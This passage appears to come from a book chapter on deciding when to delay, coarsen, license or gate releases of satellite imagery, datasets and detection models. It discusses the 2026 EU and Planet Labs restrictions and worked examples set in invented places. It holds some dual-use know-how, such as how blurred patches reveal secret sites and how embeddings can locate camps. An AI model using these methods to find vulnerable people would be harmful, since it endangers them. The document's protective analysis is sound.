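Those percentages describe American public data from two decades ago, when nobody sold daily images of most of the world's land. A count of single datasets can also miss the mosaic effect. The questions are still useful, though, and the first two can go into a rough formula. If an attack would kill *H* people, *u* is the probability that the attacker would use the image to carry it out, and *a* is the probability that the attacker could find the same thing elsewhere, then withholding the image prevents

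*H* × *u* × (1 − *a*)

deaths on average.

Suppose a satellite company photographs Maressa, an invented port in a country at war. The picture shows a frigate at the quay, a fuel depot, and a block of flats that a missile hit that morning. For each target, the frigate and the depot, the company guesses that an attack would kill 50 people and that there is a 10 per cent chance the enemy would use the picture to carry one out. The enemy has a 30 per cent chance of finding the frigate some other way, and a 95 per cent chance of knowing where the depot is. Withholding the picture would then save an expected 50 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 3.5, lives for the frigate, but only 50 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25, for the depot.

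The company has to weigh that against how useful the picture of the flats is to rescuers looking for a clear road and to reporters trying to establish who fired. Even that part of the picture is somewhat useful to the enemy, because it shows how far from the depot the missile landed.

### What a delay buys

Delayed release means publishing an image only after a fixed time has passed since its capture. It works best for things that move. If the frigate leaves as soon as the satellite has passed and sails at 15 knots, or 15 nautical miles an hour, it can be 360 nautical miles away when a 24-hour delay ends. The area it could have reached is

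*A* = π(*vt*)²

where *v* is its speed and *t* is the delay. On open sea, that is about 407,000 square nautical miles, or 1.4 million square kilometres. Because the formula squares the time, a 12-hour delay would leave only a quarter of that area to search.

Coastlines and any clues to where the ship was going shrink the area. If the enemy can guess the ship's heading to within 10 degrees either way and its speed to between 12 and 18 knots, the area after 24 hours is about 18,000 square nautical miles, or 4 per cent of the full circle.

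A delay does not hide where the depot is, because the depot will not have moved after a day or a year. It can hide the depot's current condition, such as which tanks are burning, until that condition has changed. It does little to hide routines, because a year of old pictures shows which day the tankers come just as well as a year of new ones.

Most military objects stay in place longer than the frigate but not as long as the depot. The table shows the chance that each object is still in place when its picture is released, based on the same invented average stays as the earlier example of ageing images. The European Union or Planet Labs used each of the three delays in 2026.

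| Object | Average stay | 24-hour delay | 4-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launcher | 12 hours | 14% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Parked aircraft | 3 days | 72% | 26% | 1% |
| Temporary camp | 60 days | 98% | 94% | 79% |
| Headquarters building | 20 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Delaying imagery by a day does little to protect a parked aircraft, while a two-week delay gives nearly all the protection that any delay can. A longer delay mainly hides things that don't move, and only if the attacker has no older image of them.

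A delay is a good choice when an image's value for harmful uses fades faster than its value for useful ones. The picture's value for finding a parked aircraft fades over three days on average, so a 14-day delay removes 99 per cent of it. If its value as evidence in court fades in the same way over an average of ten years, the delay removes only 0.4 per cent. If its value to a rescue team fades over two days, the delay removes 99.9 per cent. The company at Maressa could therefore delay the public release to protect the frigate, but it would have to send the rescuers their part of the picture at once.

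### Coarsening and visible blurring

Coarsening an image means merging neighbouring pixels. If the company averages each block of 10 by 10 pixels, an image with pixels 30 centimetres wide becomes one with pixels 3 metres wide, in which a lorry is at best a smudge. A block of flats 60 metres long and 15 metres wide still covers about 100 pixels, enough to show whether half of it has collapsed.

Coarsening the imagery would be a good compromise for hiding the lorries, but not the frigate. The frigate is 130 metres long, so it spans 43 pixels at 3 metres per pixel and 13 at 10 metres. Coarsening hides small things before large ones, so any resolution that hides the ship also hides the flats.

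Blurring only the sensitive parts of a picture keeps the rest sharp, but it marks the places that someone wanted to hide. *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* (2018), by Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Yandex Maps, a Russian service, had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey. Some were large airfields that anyone would notice, but others were plain buildings in city blocks that nobody would otherwise have had reason to pick out. The edges of the patches also showed each site's extent, and a reader could look up the same spot on an unblurred map.

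Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings, of which 300 are secret military stores. A searcher with no other clue would have to check about 667 buildings, on average, to find each store. If a mapmaker blurs only the stores, the searcher has to check just one. The mapmaker could also blur 2,700 ordinary buildings as decoys, but one blurred patch in ten would still be a store, and thousands of residents would lose clear imagery of their area.

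Painting false fields over a site draws less attention than blurring it, but a rescue team may use the falsified map, and comparing the image with another supplier's reveals the change. If part of an image must be withheld, the company should leave out a large block, as with the village in Orvane. At Maressa, it could publish a crop of the streets around the flats that leaves out the whole waterfront.

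### Shutter control and the American rules of 2020

A government can overrule the company on these choices. According to Columbia Journalism Review, American satellite operators have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 1992. The licence allows for shutter control, a government's legal power to stop a satellite company from collecting or releasing images of an area. The constitutional protection of the press is much less of an obstacle to such an order because the order goes to a satellite company instead of a newspaper.

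The US government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. That kept the images from everyone else without an order that somebody could challenge.

New rules in 2020 limited the power by making RAND's second question part of licensing. They sort satellite systems by whether similar images are available from other sellers. If companies outside American control sell substantially the same images, the system is in the lowest tier, and the government can't order its operator to stop temporarily. Systems with only American competitors, or with none, remain subject to such orders. Restrictions must also apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

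An older American law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment of 1996, uses a similar comparison for images of Israel. It bars American companies from selling images of the country that are more detailed than those commercially available from elsewhere. For years the regulator set the limit at 2 metres, and applied it to the Palestinian territories too. A French satellite's 50-centimetre images had been on sale since 2012, but the regulator did not relax the limit to 40 centimetres until 2020. At the new limit, a 5-metre car is more than 12 pixels long in an image, up from 2.5.

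Unlike blurring, limiting resolution across a whole country doesn't point to any particular building. But it removes small details everywhere, including damage to ordinary homes. The eight years of foreign competition before the change also suggest that a rule based on availability protects nobody unless someone regularly checks what is available.

### Germany's sensitivity check

Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 requires companies that sell detailed images from German satellites to check the sensitivity of each order. They use criteria the government has set, including how much the image shows, which area it covers, how old it will be on delivery, who is asking and where the data will go. If an order passes, the company can deliver it without government approval; otherwise it needs a permit from the federal export control office.

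This approach has clear advantages for the Maressa company. It considers the criteria together, so an image that fails today may pass next week, once the ship has left. Officials also see only the difficult orders. But, like other customer screening, it can miss a buyer who gives a false name or passes on a copy.

### The European delay over the Gulf of Oman

The free European images had no publicly known comparable restriction until July 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman. The United States had requested the delay on 26 May. The Council justified it by saying that other states or armed groups might use the data in ways that threatened the interests of the EU or its allies.

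The one-day delay was sensible given how fast ships move. The corners listed in the decision enclose a little over 100,000 square kilometres, and a ship at 15 knots could cross the longest diagonal in under 18 hours. A ship in any picture could therefore have left the area before the picture was released. The delay also made little difference to most users. With a Sentinel-2 pass every five days, the newest cloud-free picture is 2.5 days old on average, and the delay makes it 3.5.

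The procedure was less well suited to moving ships. The Council approved the delay on 13 July, 48 days after the request. It also published the coordinates, so any reader could see which area of sea the United States was worried about, much as they could from a blurred patch on an image.

Two weeks after the decision was published, a correction in the EU's official journal declared it "null and void", according to an AFP story published by Noovo Info, *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The Commission would not explain why. In late October, Bellingcat reported that delays continued in four zones: the eastern Mediterranean with the Israeli coast, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. It also found that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been coming out more than 24 hours late since March, well before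 the American request about the Gulf of Oman.

On 5 November, an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but did not confirm where they applied, and added that such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise. Secrecy avoids drawing attention to a place, but when there is no new image of a flooded coast, users such as relief agencies can't tell whether the satellite missed the area, the system failed or someone is withholding the picture. The EU could announce that delays exist, how long they last and who approved them, and publish the exact areas afterwards.

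### Planet's blackout

The largest restriction of 2026 began on 6 March, a week into the Iran war, when the company Planet Labs put a 96-hour hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. A few days later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Aaj News' *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (2026) dates the notice of this change to 9 March, and Columbia Journalism Review dates it to 11 March. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

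On 4 April the delay became indefinite. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery suppliers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" for the area. Planet would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. It expected the policy to last until the war ended, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Planet Labs will indefinitely withhold satellite images related to the conflict* (2026).

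The hold also covered images going back to 8 March. On the 14-day schedule, customers should by then have had access to images up to about 21 March, so Planet was apparently taking back nearly two weeks of images that some customers could already have copied.

Because Washington made a request instead of giving an order under a licence, the limits in the 2020 rules did not clearly apply. Nobody had to show that the area and the period were kept to a minimum. Planet could in theory have refused, but Ollie Ballinger, a researcher quoted in *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026), says imagery companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the government is their main customer. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50 per cent last year.

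Vantor, the other large American supplier, described its restrictions as company policy and said the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026). Vantor's long-standing wartime limits were in force in parts of the Middle East. Arana's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) had already reported in March that both companies were delaying or blocking images.

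A standing policy is better than an improvised one because customers can plan for it, but it doesn't guarantee an even-handed result. Early in the war, Vantor released some sharp images to the press, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, and within days its occasional releases from the Gulf stopped. Every picture may have been accurate, but readers saw much more of one side's losses than of the other's.

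Nathaniel Raymond, who led the analysis of El Fasher at Yale, called the limits "business as usual". Both companies had restricted images of Gaza in October 2023. Raymond thought the difference in 2026 was that the public knew about the limits. But the new restrictions were unprecedented in scope and length.

### The position in early December 2026

Planet seems to have loosened its hold in the summer, but the evidence is thin. On 5 July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that the company had restored its Middle East images. Four days later, MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026) still said that access to commercial images was under strict government control. The two reports may have concerned different customers or areas. American operations against Iran resumed that month and could have led Planet to tighten its rules again,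 but neither report establishes that it did.

By autumn, customers could get more imagery. On 6 October, the reseller Apollo Mapping told clients in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. Over the previous six months, those zones had extended even to some places in Europe and North America. Planet had also given the press a picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

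That picture illustrates a report that the restrictions were continuing. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video of 11 November, which reported restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's restrictions affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. NEWSru's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) followed on 2 December, again citing the Times.

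The last two reports may be based on the same video, so they add less than independent reports would. Still, none of the newest reports mentions a general restoration of access. In early December, the restricted area was probably smaller than in the spring, but customers probably still could not get many images of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and had no public end date for the restrictions.

Congress may make the arrangement more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies, especially those that regularly supply the government.

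### Whether the blackout protected anyone

The blackout does badly on RAND's second question. Iran had its own satellite with half-metre resolution and reportedly had Russian help, and there is no public evidence that it used an American supplier's images. In the formula, *a* was probably close to 1 for Iran. It would have been lower for a militia or sympathiser with no satellite, so the restrictions may have prevented some attacks without the public knowing.

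Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told Columbia Journalism Review: "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem ..."

The table's figures support Lair's claim about aircraft. Most camps would still be in place after two weeks, but an enemy's own satellite could easily find a camp in that time, and withholding the American images would not prevent that.

The best argument for delaying the release of some images longer is that damage can take months to repair. If a radar takes six months to replace, a two-week-old image of the wreck still shows the enemy a gap in the defences. That could justify a longer delay for a few small areas around bases, but it is a poor argument for withholding all imagery from Gaza to Iran.

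Some critics doubt that protecting troops was the only aim. Lair guessed that the indefinite hold was a response to embarrassing revelations, such as the images of the school in Minab. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar (now Vantor), suspects it was meant to restrict the American public's view of the war. The breadth of the hold fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since officials who fear for their troops may also ask for a broader hold than they need.

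The restrictions did not hide the damage to American bases, if that was their aim. In May, The Washington Post documented damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Its reporters started with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*.

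A 10-metre image can't show what kind of radar stood on a site, but it can show whether the roof of a building that looks burned in the Iranian picture was pale one week and black the next. That is enough to catch many forgeries. Delaying imagery by 24 hours would hardly have affected this work, but withholding European imagery indefinitely would have removed its main independent check.

Because of the blackout, the count relied on pictures that Iran chose to publish, and Iran had good reason to leave out its misses. The reporters found ten more damaged structures in older Planet images, so the Iranian set left out some hits too. The total is good evidence of the minimum damage Iran did, but it can't reliably show how accurate its missiles were. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence in the pictures.

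### What reporters lost

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Planet's first hold on imagery lasted 96 hours, longer than that period. No single delay can satisfy both Strick and someone worried about parked aircraft, which would have a 37 per cent chance of still being in place after 72 hours.

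The solution is to treat places differently. A supplier could release pictures of a bombed school within hours and hold those of a runway for two weeks. Planet's case-by-case system allows this, but its value depends on how fast the company decides and whether the government whose missile hit the school can influence the decision. The early pictures of Minab, from before the long delays, helped reporters show that the strike was probably American while the Pentagon was still disputing it.

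Daily coverage also helped reporters find events they hadn't been told about. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said his team used Planet's images to find new stories and to track ships that smuggled stolen grain and falsified their positions. A single Airbus image, at a few hundred dollars, is a good substitute when a reporter knows where and when to look, but a poor one for regular monitoring. At $300 an image, viewing 15 bases every day for a month would cost a newsroom $135,000.

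Free images showed large changes on the ground surprisingly well. News organisations used Copernicus data to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, tankers apparently loading at Iran's main oil terminal, and a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres. Columbro describes how Conflict Ecology, a research group at Oregon State University, estimated earthquake damage in Venezuela from Sentinel-1 radar.

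These images cannot show small things, however they are processed. Seen from above, a person covers about 0.15 per cent of a 10-metre pixel. Five hundred people packed together at an aid distribution point might darken two or three pixels, which nobody could identify as a crowd. Joseph Clark of The Economist, whom Columbro cites, says that only high-resolution commercial images could document such crowds in Gaza and the massacre in El Fasher. Abdel-Ghani mentions a tool from 2023 that maps destruction in Gaza by combining European images with high-resolution American ones. Without the high-resolution images, its users have trouble telling what kind of building was destroyed and what weapon destroyed it.

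The Times video also lists losses that have little to do with the war: safety checks on refugee camps, assessments of what displaced people need and monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme.

A shortage of real images also makes forgeries harder to expose. In July, Google Earth introduced an AI tool that could generate false satellite pictures, then withdrew it after criticism. Henk van Ess, an expert on open sources, had asked it for scenes that included a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and it produced them all. A newsroom that can buy a picture of the hospital from the same day can disprove such an image in an hour. If the latest available picture is two months old, it can't rule out that the crater appeared since then.

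### Other suppliers and national satellites

Reporters and researchers who lost Planet's images turned to Airbus and to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply its own images of the restricted areas. If customers stay with the new suppliers, a future American request will cover less of the market, and the government will also have less power under the 2020 rules to make it mandatory.

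In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images that the US government had bought for it. Vantor and other companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites. The 2026 blackout gave the Gulf states another reason to want them. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. It has five radar satellites that produce images at 25-centimetre resolution, and Washington can't switch them off.

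Kelevitch argues that owning satellites has not made the Gulf states independent of foreign governments, but has changed which ones they depend on. The Emirati satellites come from a partnership with Finland's ICEYE, and Finland is subject to EU export controls. Saudi Arabia, which has much weaker satellites, signed a defence agreement in August with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have military or national imaging systems. But Turkey's sharpest optical satellite came from European manufacturers, and Pakistan launches its satellites from China.

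That may still be worth the money. A state that depends on three foreign suppliers with different interests is harder to cut off from imagery than one that depends on a single American company. Civilians gain less, because a defence ministry with its own satellite has no duty to share its images and may be as keen as Washington to hide its losses.

Greer's non-profit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite that would serve humanitarian workers and journalists and would not depend on defence contracts. It still has to raise the money, find a country outside American control to license the satellite, and work out how to keep the images from people who would misuse them.

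## Choosing a licence and a form of release for data and models

When Planet withdrew two weeks of images in April, it could not withdraw the copies that customers had already saved. The relief agency working near Varrow has to consider this before sharing its dataset of traced shelters and the detection model trained on it, both of which other agencies would like.

The dataset and the model endanger different people. The dataset shows where the families in the valley are living. Anyone who runs the model on new images can look for families the agency has never heard of, even though the model holds no list of places. Deleting the coordinates from the dataset would partly protect the families in the valley but not these other families.

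### What a licence can do

A licence is an owner's permission to use something, usually on conditions. If a user breaks the conditions, the owner can ask a court for compensation or for an order to stop. The owner can sometimes do this even if the licence was free. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software for model railways, an American appeals court held that a user who ignores the conditions of a free licence may be infringing copyright.

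Nothing in the released file enforces the licence's conditions. A model that detects shelters works as well for a militia as for a water engineer. To enforce the conditions, the owner must learn of the misuse, identify the user, prove what happened and find a court with jurisdiction over the user.

A licence will therefore deter a user who cares only about the costs and benefits if

*p* × *L* > *G*

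where *p* is the probability that the owner catches the user and wins, *L* is what the user would then lose, and *G* is the gain from breaking the terms. Suppose a mining company could save €500,000 by using a map that its licence bars it from using. If *p* is 20 per cent and the company would lose €5 million in damages and cancelled contracts, its expected loss is €1 million, so it should buy other data. A militia that nobody can sue has an *L* of almost zero, and no wording will deter it.

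It can also be unclear whom a licence binds. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, wrote the *ImpACT License High Risk* for AI models and data. It applies to anyone who clicks to accept it or merely accesses or uses the material. American courts usually want evidence that a person had reasonable notice of such terms, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have seen them. Copyright doesn't depend on agreement, so it could still bind that person, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

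### Open, non-commercial and use-restricted licences

An open licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the material for any purpose, though it may require them to credit the owner. It suits a small aid group that has no lawyer and needs the file today, but it offers no protection against misuse.

A non-commercial licence bars use for profit. It would forbid a dishonest roofing firm from using a damage map to find customers, but could also stop an insurer from using the map to pay claims faster. A militia searching for members of a minority isn't trying to make money, so it might not break the terms.

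A use-restricted licence lists forbidden purposes. Ai2 designed its ImpACT licences to set permissions according to the potential risks of each model or dataset. Under the *ImpACT License Low Risk*, users may pass on the material and anything they derive from it if they impose the same restrictions on the next user. The protection therefore depends on everyone who passes the material on. If each person independently keeps the terms attached 90 per cent of the time, about 59 per cent of copies still have them after five handovers (0.9⁵).

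The purposes a licence forbids are also hard to word well. In the Kelvarra flood, a seemingly sensible ban on military use of a shelter detector could have stopped an army helicopter crew from using the detector to find stranded families.

There is little evidence on how many users obey such restrictions, partly because owners cannot see what people do on their own computers. There is better evidence that licence information is often missing. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites showed no licence for about 70 per cent of them. When no licence is shown, users can break a restriction without knowing it exists.

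### Rights in a picture and in the facts it shows

The agency bought its image of the valley, so the satellite company's rights matter as well as the agency's. Copyright lets the company object if someone republishes the picture, but gives it no control over the facts the picture shows, such as the fact that 400 shelters stand beside a track. This follows from the reasoning in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court held that copyright did not cover the names and numbers in a telephone directory.

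Other rights can restrict more than copyright does. Under European Union law, the maker of a database can object if someone takes a substantial part of it, provided that gathering or checking the contents took substantial investment. A sales contract can also forbid the buyer to publish outlines traced from an image, even where copyright would allow it. But the contract binds only the buyer, not a stranger who reads about the shelters in the agency's report.

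The agency should therefore check its contract before it releases the tracings. Permission from the satellite company would settle questions of ownership, but it would not settle whether the release is safe for the families in the valley, who are not a party to the contract.

### What five projects chose

Ma and colleagues put the EO-Gym data and their tuned model online. They wrote that EO-Gym follows the licences and access terms of the original data providers. They also said they did not endorse tracking individuals, but such a statement is much weaker than a licence condition.

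Ai2 released OlmoEarth, a family of models that other people can adapt to make maps from satellite data. The code, training data and weights are all public, according to *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Patrick Beukema of Ai2 told Fortune that organisations working on important problems find it extremely hard to connect so many satellites and sensors, and that the technology should be publicly available and easy to use (*Inside the new open source AI that helps anyone track a changing planet*, 2025). Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists OlmoEarth code under the custom OlmoEarth Artifact License, which reportedly bars military uses and extractive uses such as mining.

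That ban would fit the most likely commercial misuse. The models learned from free satellite data at 10 metres per pixel, which can show a new clearing but not a single vehicle. A mining company also has assets it could lose in court. But the company might not need OlmoEarth. Herzog and colleagues adapted OlmoEarth and up to 12 rival models to 29 tasks. OlmoEarth did best on 19, and at least one rival matched or beat it on the other 10.

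Qian and colleagues took more care over what went into EarthWhere, their benchmark for working out where pictures were taken. They excluded images with personally identifying information and removed the hidden metadata. In their ethics statement, they suggest recommending access only to vetted researchers and providing redacted versions where appropriate. But they also announce an open release on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where a recommendation cannot stop anyone from downloading the files.

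*ChronoEarth-492K* (Si, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 492,354 image squares from NASA's EO-1 satellite, taken between 2001 and 2017. Its licence allows only non-commercial research, although the original images are in the public domain. A company could get the originals from USGS and repeat the processing, so the licence mainly protects the researchers' work. One of the land-cover maps they used as labels is available only for academic research, which may explain their choice of licence.

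The ChronoEarth files keep the place and date of every image. The folder name identifies the square on a global grid, the file name gives the day, and the file itself holds the coordinates. Removing the locations would require cleaning all three and the master index. At 30 metres per pixel, however, a single shelter is far too small to see.

In *APERTURE*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) present a dataset covering 800 industrial sites in India, China and the United States, including nuclear plants and oil refineries. They publish the coordinates and a script for downloading each image from Esri, a mapping company, but not the images themselves. They warn that all users, including those at non-profits, must comply with Esri's terms.

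This respects the rights in the images but still publishes the locations. The coordinates came from public government records, so no individual location was secret. Collecting them in one file, sorted by type of site, adds risk because a program can join that file to other data. Once the map data are loaded, Li's software, which finds map records from coordinates, takes about 5 milliseconds per image, so it could look up all 800 sites in about four seconds.

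| Project | What is public | Condition | Risk it addresses | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-Gym | Data and model | Terms of the source datasets | Breach of other owners' rights | Harmful use of the model |
| OlmoEarth | Code, training data and weights | Reported ban on military and extractive uses | Misuse by firms with assets to lose | Misuse by people nobody can sue |
| EarthWhere | Benchmark | Vetted researchers suggested | Stalking and covert tracking | Anyone can ignore the suggestion |
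| ChronoEarth | Images with place and date | Non-commercial research | Commercial use of the researchers' work | Harmful use that makes no profit |
| Aperture | Coordinates and a download script | Esri's terms for the images | Breach of image rights | Linking by location |

Restricting a labelled dataset protects people only if a model needs the labels. Aperture works without labelled training images. It prompts a general model to check an image for particular parts of a facility, then uses the answers to classify the facility as one of six types. With Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, it scored 80.2 on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false identifications. When Mondal and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma's answers for labelled sites in the same country, the score rose to 84.5.

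So withholding the labels would have lowered a user's score by only about 4 points. But every picture in that test showed one of the six types, so the score doesn't measure how well Gemma would find unknown sites in open country. Labels helped much more in EO-Gym, where training more than doubled a small model's score for comparing dates. Before restricting the shelter dataset, the agency should test how well a general model detects shelters without it.

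### From public datasets to a model that anyone can run

EO-Gym also shows how conditions can get lost between a dataset and a model. One of its eight source datasets is xBD, the building-damage dataset, which has a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. Another source, DOTA, contains images from Google Earth and Chinese satellites, and the owners of those images set their own terms.

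Licence information can first be lost when someone combines the datasets. A user who sees one download page may read one set of terms and miss the others. The coded file names that Ma and colleagues used make the test fairer, but a person who finds a stray image can no longer tell from its name which licence applies.

Next, OpenAI's models wrote the worked examples for training. An example might record that an agent fetched an earlier picture, compared two outlines and reported a destroyed building. It contains facts from xBD but needn't contain its pixels, so lawyers could disagree about whether the xBD licence still covers it. OpenAI's terms for its models' output may also apply.

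Training on the examples then changed the weights of a small Qwen model. Inspecting the weights does not reveal the xBD licence, and the law is unsettled on whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. Finally, a user can train the model further, rename it and upload it without any terms, and the next person to download it may believe it is free to use for any purpose.

Every condition can be lost along this chain even if everyone acts in good faith. The agency could reduce the losses by putting the terms in the same folder as the files, recording the source of each image in a table and naming the datasets in the model's description. These steps would help honest users comply but would not stop anyone else.

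An owner cannot recall a dataset or model once other people have downloaded it. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. It downloads in about 11 minutes at 100 megabits a second and then runs without an internet connection. The smallest of the four models in Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) has 1.4 million parameters, so even at 4 bytes each it would fit in an email attachment. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, but researchers went on using copies.

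Corrections don't reach old copies either. If a family near Varrow asks the agency to remove its shelter from the dataset, the agency can delete the outline from its own version but not from copies other people have made. Because the agency can't recall those copies, it is safer to begin with a narrow release, and the agency can give more people access later.

### Gated access to downloads

Owners who want to limit who receives a release usually use gated access, giving files only to applicants whom they have checked and who have accepted their conditions. The agency could run gated access in five steps.

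1. **Application.** The applicant names an organisation, the files it wants and the date by which it will finish with them.
2. **Identity check.** The agency phones the organisation on a number that it has found for itself, since an impostor could put a friend's number on the form.
3. **Purpose.** The applicant explains which decision depends on the data. A team planning water deliveries may need exact positions, while a researcher comparing detection methods could use outlines without coordinates.
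4. **Agreement.** Both sides sign terms on storage, sharing and deletion, and the applicant names a person who will report any leak.
5. **Audit.** The agency asks for confirmation of deletion, reads what the applicant publishes and investigates any copy that turns up elsewhere.

Marked copies can help with the last step. The agency could pick 20 outlines and move one corner of each by a pixel, either left or right, in a different pattern for each applicant. That allows 2²⁰ patterns, over a million, so the agency could trace a leaked copy to the applicant who received it. But two applicants could find the marks by comparing their copies, and a mark can only identify the source of a leak after it has happened.

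Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 10 mean harm. The checks catch 60 per cent of the 10 and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the others. On average, they let through 4 harmful applicants and refuse about 50 honest ones. The chance that at least one harmful applicant gets the files is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99 per cent. One may be enough to defeat the restriction, because anyone who has the files can copy them. The odds are much better if the agency invites only the organisations already working in the valley, because few people with harmful aims would be able to apply.

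The checks also give no way to predict what happens to the file after approval. As with the families' location in Kelvarra, each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, for example through a stolen laptop.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a copy on the public forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not get them all back. The case shows that restricting access to a popular file can protect it for only a short time. It doesn't show how many harmful applicants Meta had turned away, which would be the best measure of its vetting.

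Gated access can also exclude the people who most need the data. A university has an official website and a legal department to sign the agreement, but displaced people who organise their own water supply may have only a shared phone. The agency could accept a reference from an organisation that already knows them. It should also answer urgent requests within hours, because people may run out of water during a longer review.

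### Sharing simulated data or summaries

The agency may be able to meet some requests without sharing real images, for example by releasing images of simulated places. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AeroGround*, made about 29,000 sets of aerial and ground views in simulated towns, forests and deserts. Releasing these images exposes no one, because nobody lives in the places they show.

But simulated data may teach a model less. After training on 9,475 examples from these simulated scenes, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved from 33.3 to 35.5 per cent on questions about other simulated scenes, while people scored 93.3 per cent. Yi and colleagues tested both on simulated views, so the gain on real pictures could be even smaller. If simulated shelters did train a good detector, it would also find real families, so releasing simulated data would protect only the people in the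 agency's own image.

Another option is for the agency to publish only the total number of shelters in each district each year, without exact locations or months. A donor could still see that the need had doubled. As with any coarsening, the protection depends on the district, because a total for a district with only one habitable valley is almost as revealing as a map.

A third option is to publish embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from images. Similar places get similar lists. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, gives each 10-metre square of land a list of 64 numbers for each year. One such collection is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its description includes a warning that each sample represents a whole year, unlike a satellite image taken on one day.

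Nobody can look at a yearly embedding and see a roof, and it doesn't show weekly patterns such as lorries arriving on Thursdays. If it were a simple average, a camp that stood for three weeks would contribute about 6 per cent of the year's value. AlphaEarth combines its images in a more complicated way, so that figure is a rough guide, but a short-lived camp is clearly harder to detect than a permanent village.

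Embeddings still reveal what kind of place each square is, because that is their purpose. If each list has a length of 1, a user can measure how alike two places are by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results:

*s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₆₄*b*₆₄

Two places with identical lists score 1. If each list had only two numbers, a known clearing at (0.8, 0.6) and another clearing at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, while the known clearing and a patch of forest at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. A user with one example of a clearing could rank every square in a region by its score against that example.

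Herzog and colleagues tested how much information their own models' embeddings preserve. They left the models unchanged and gave the embeddings to very simple classifiers, one of which labels each new place according to the known examples with the most similar embeddings. The 24 tasks included recognising brick kilns and telling crops apart, and OlmoEarth did best on 15 of them. The tests show that researchers use embeddings to recognise particular kinds of sites as well as broad types of land, although none of the tests covered camps or isolated villages.

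Embeddings would therefore do little to protect the village in Orvane. The numbers for each square in its clearing probably differ a lot from those for the surrounding forest. Even the missing dates offer limited protection where free images exist, because anyone can run OlmoEarth on a few months of Sentinel data to compute more precisely dated embeddings. A yearly summary better protects images that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as the agency's 30-centimetre picture.

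The agency could publish its yearly district totals and training code, and give the exact outlines only to the teams delivering aid in the valley. Whether it releases its shelter detector should depend on how much better the detector is than a general model. If a general model anyone can download finds shelters almost as well, withholding the detector would mainly inconvenience other relief workers. If the detector is much better, the agency should keep the weights on its own computers and let approved colleagues submit images for analysis.

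## Controlling access to a running agent

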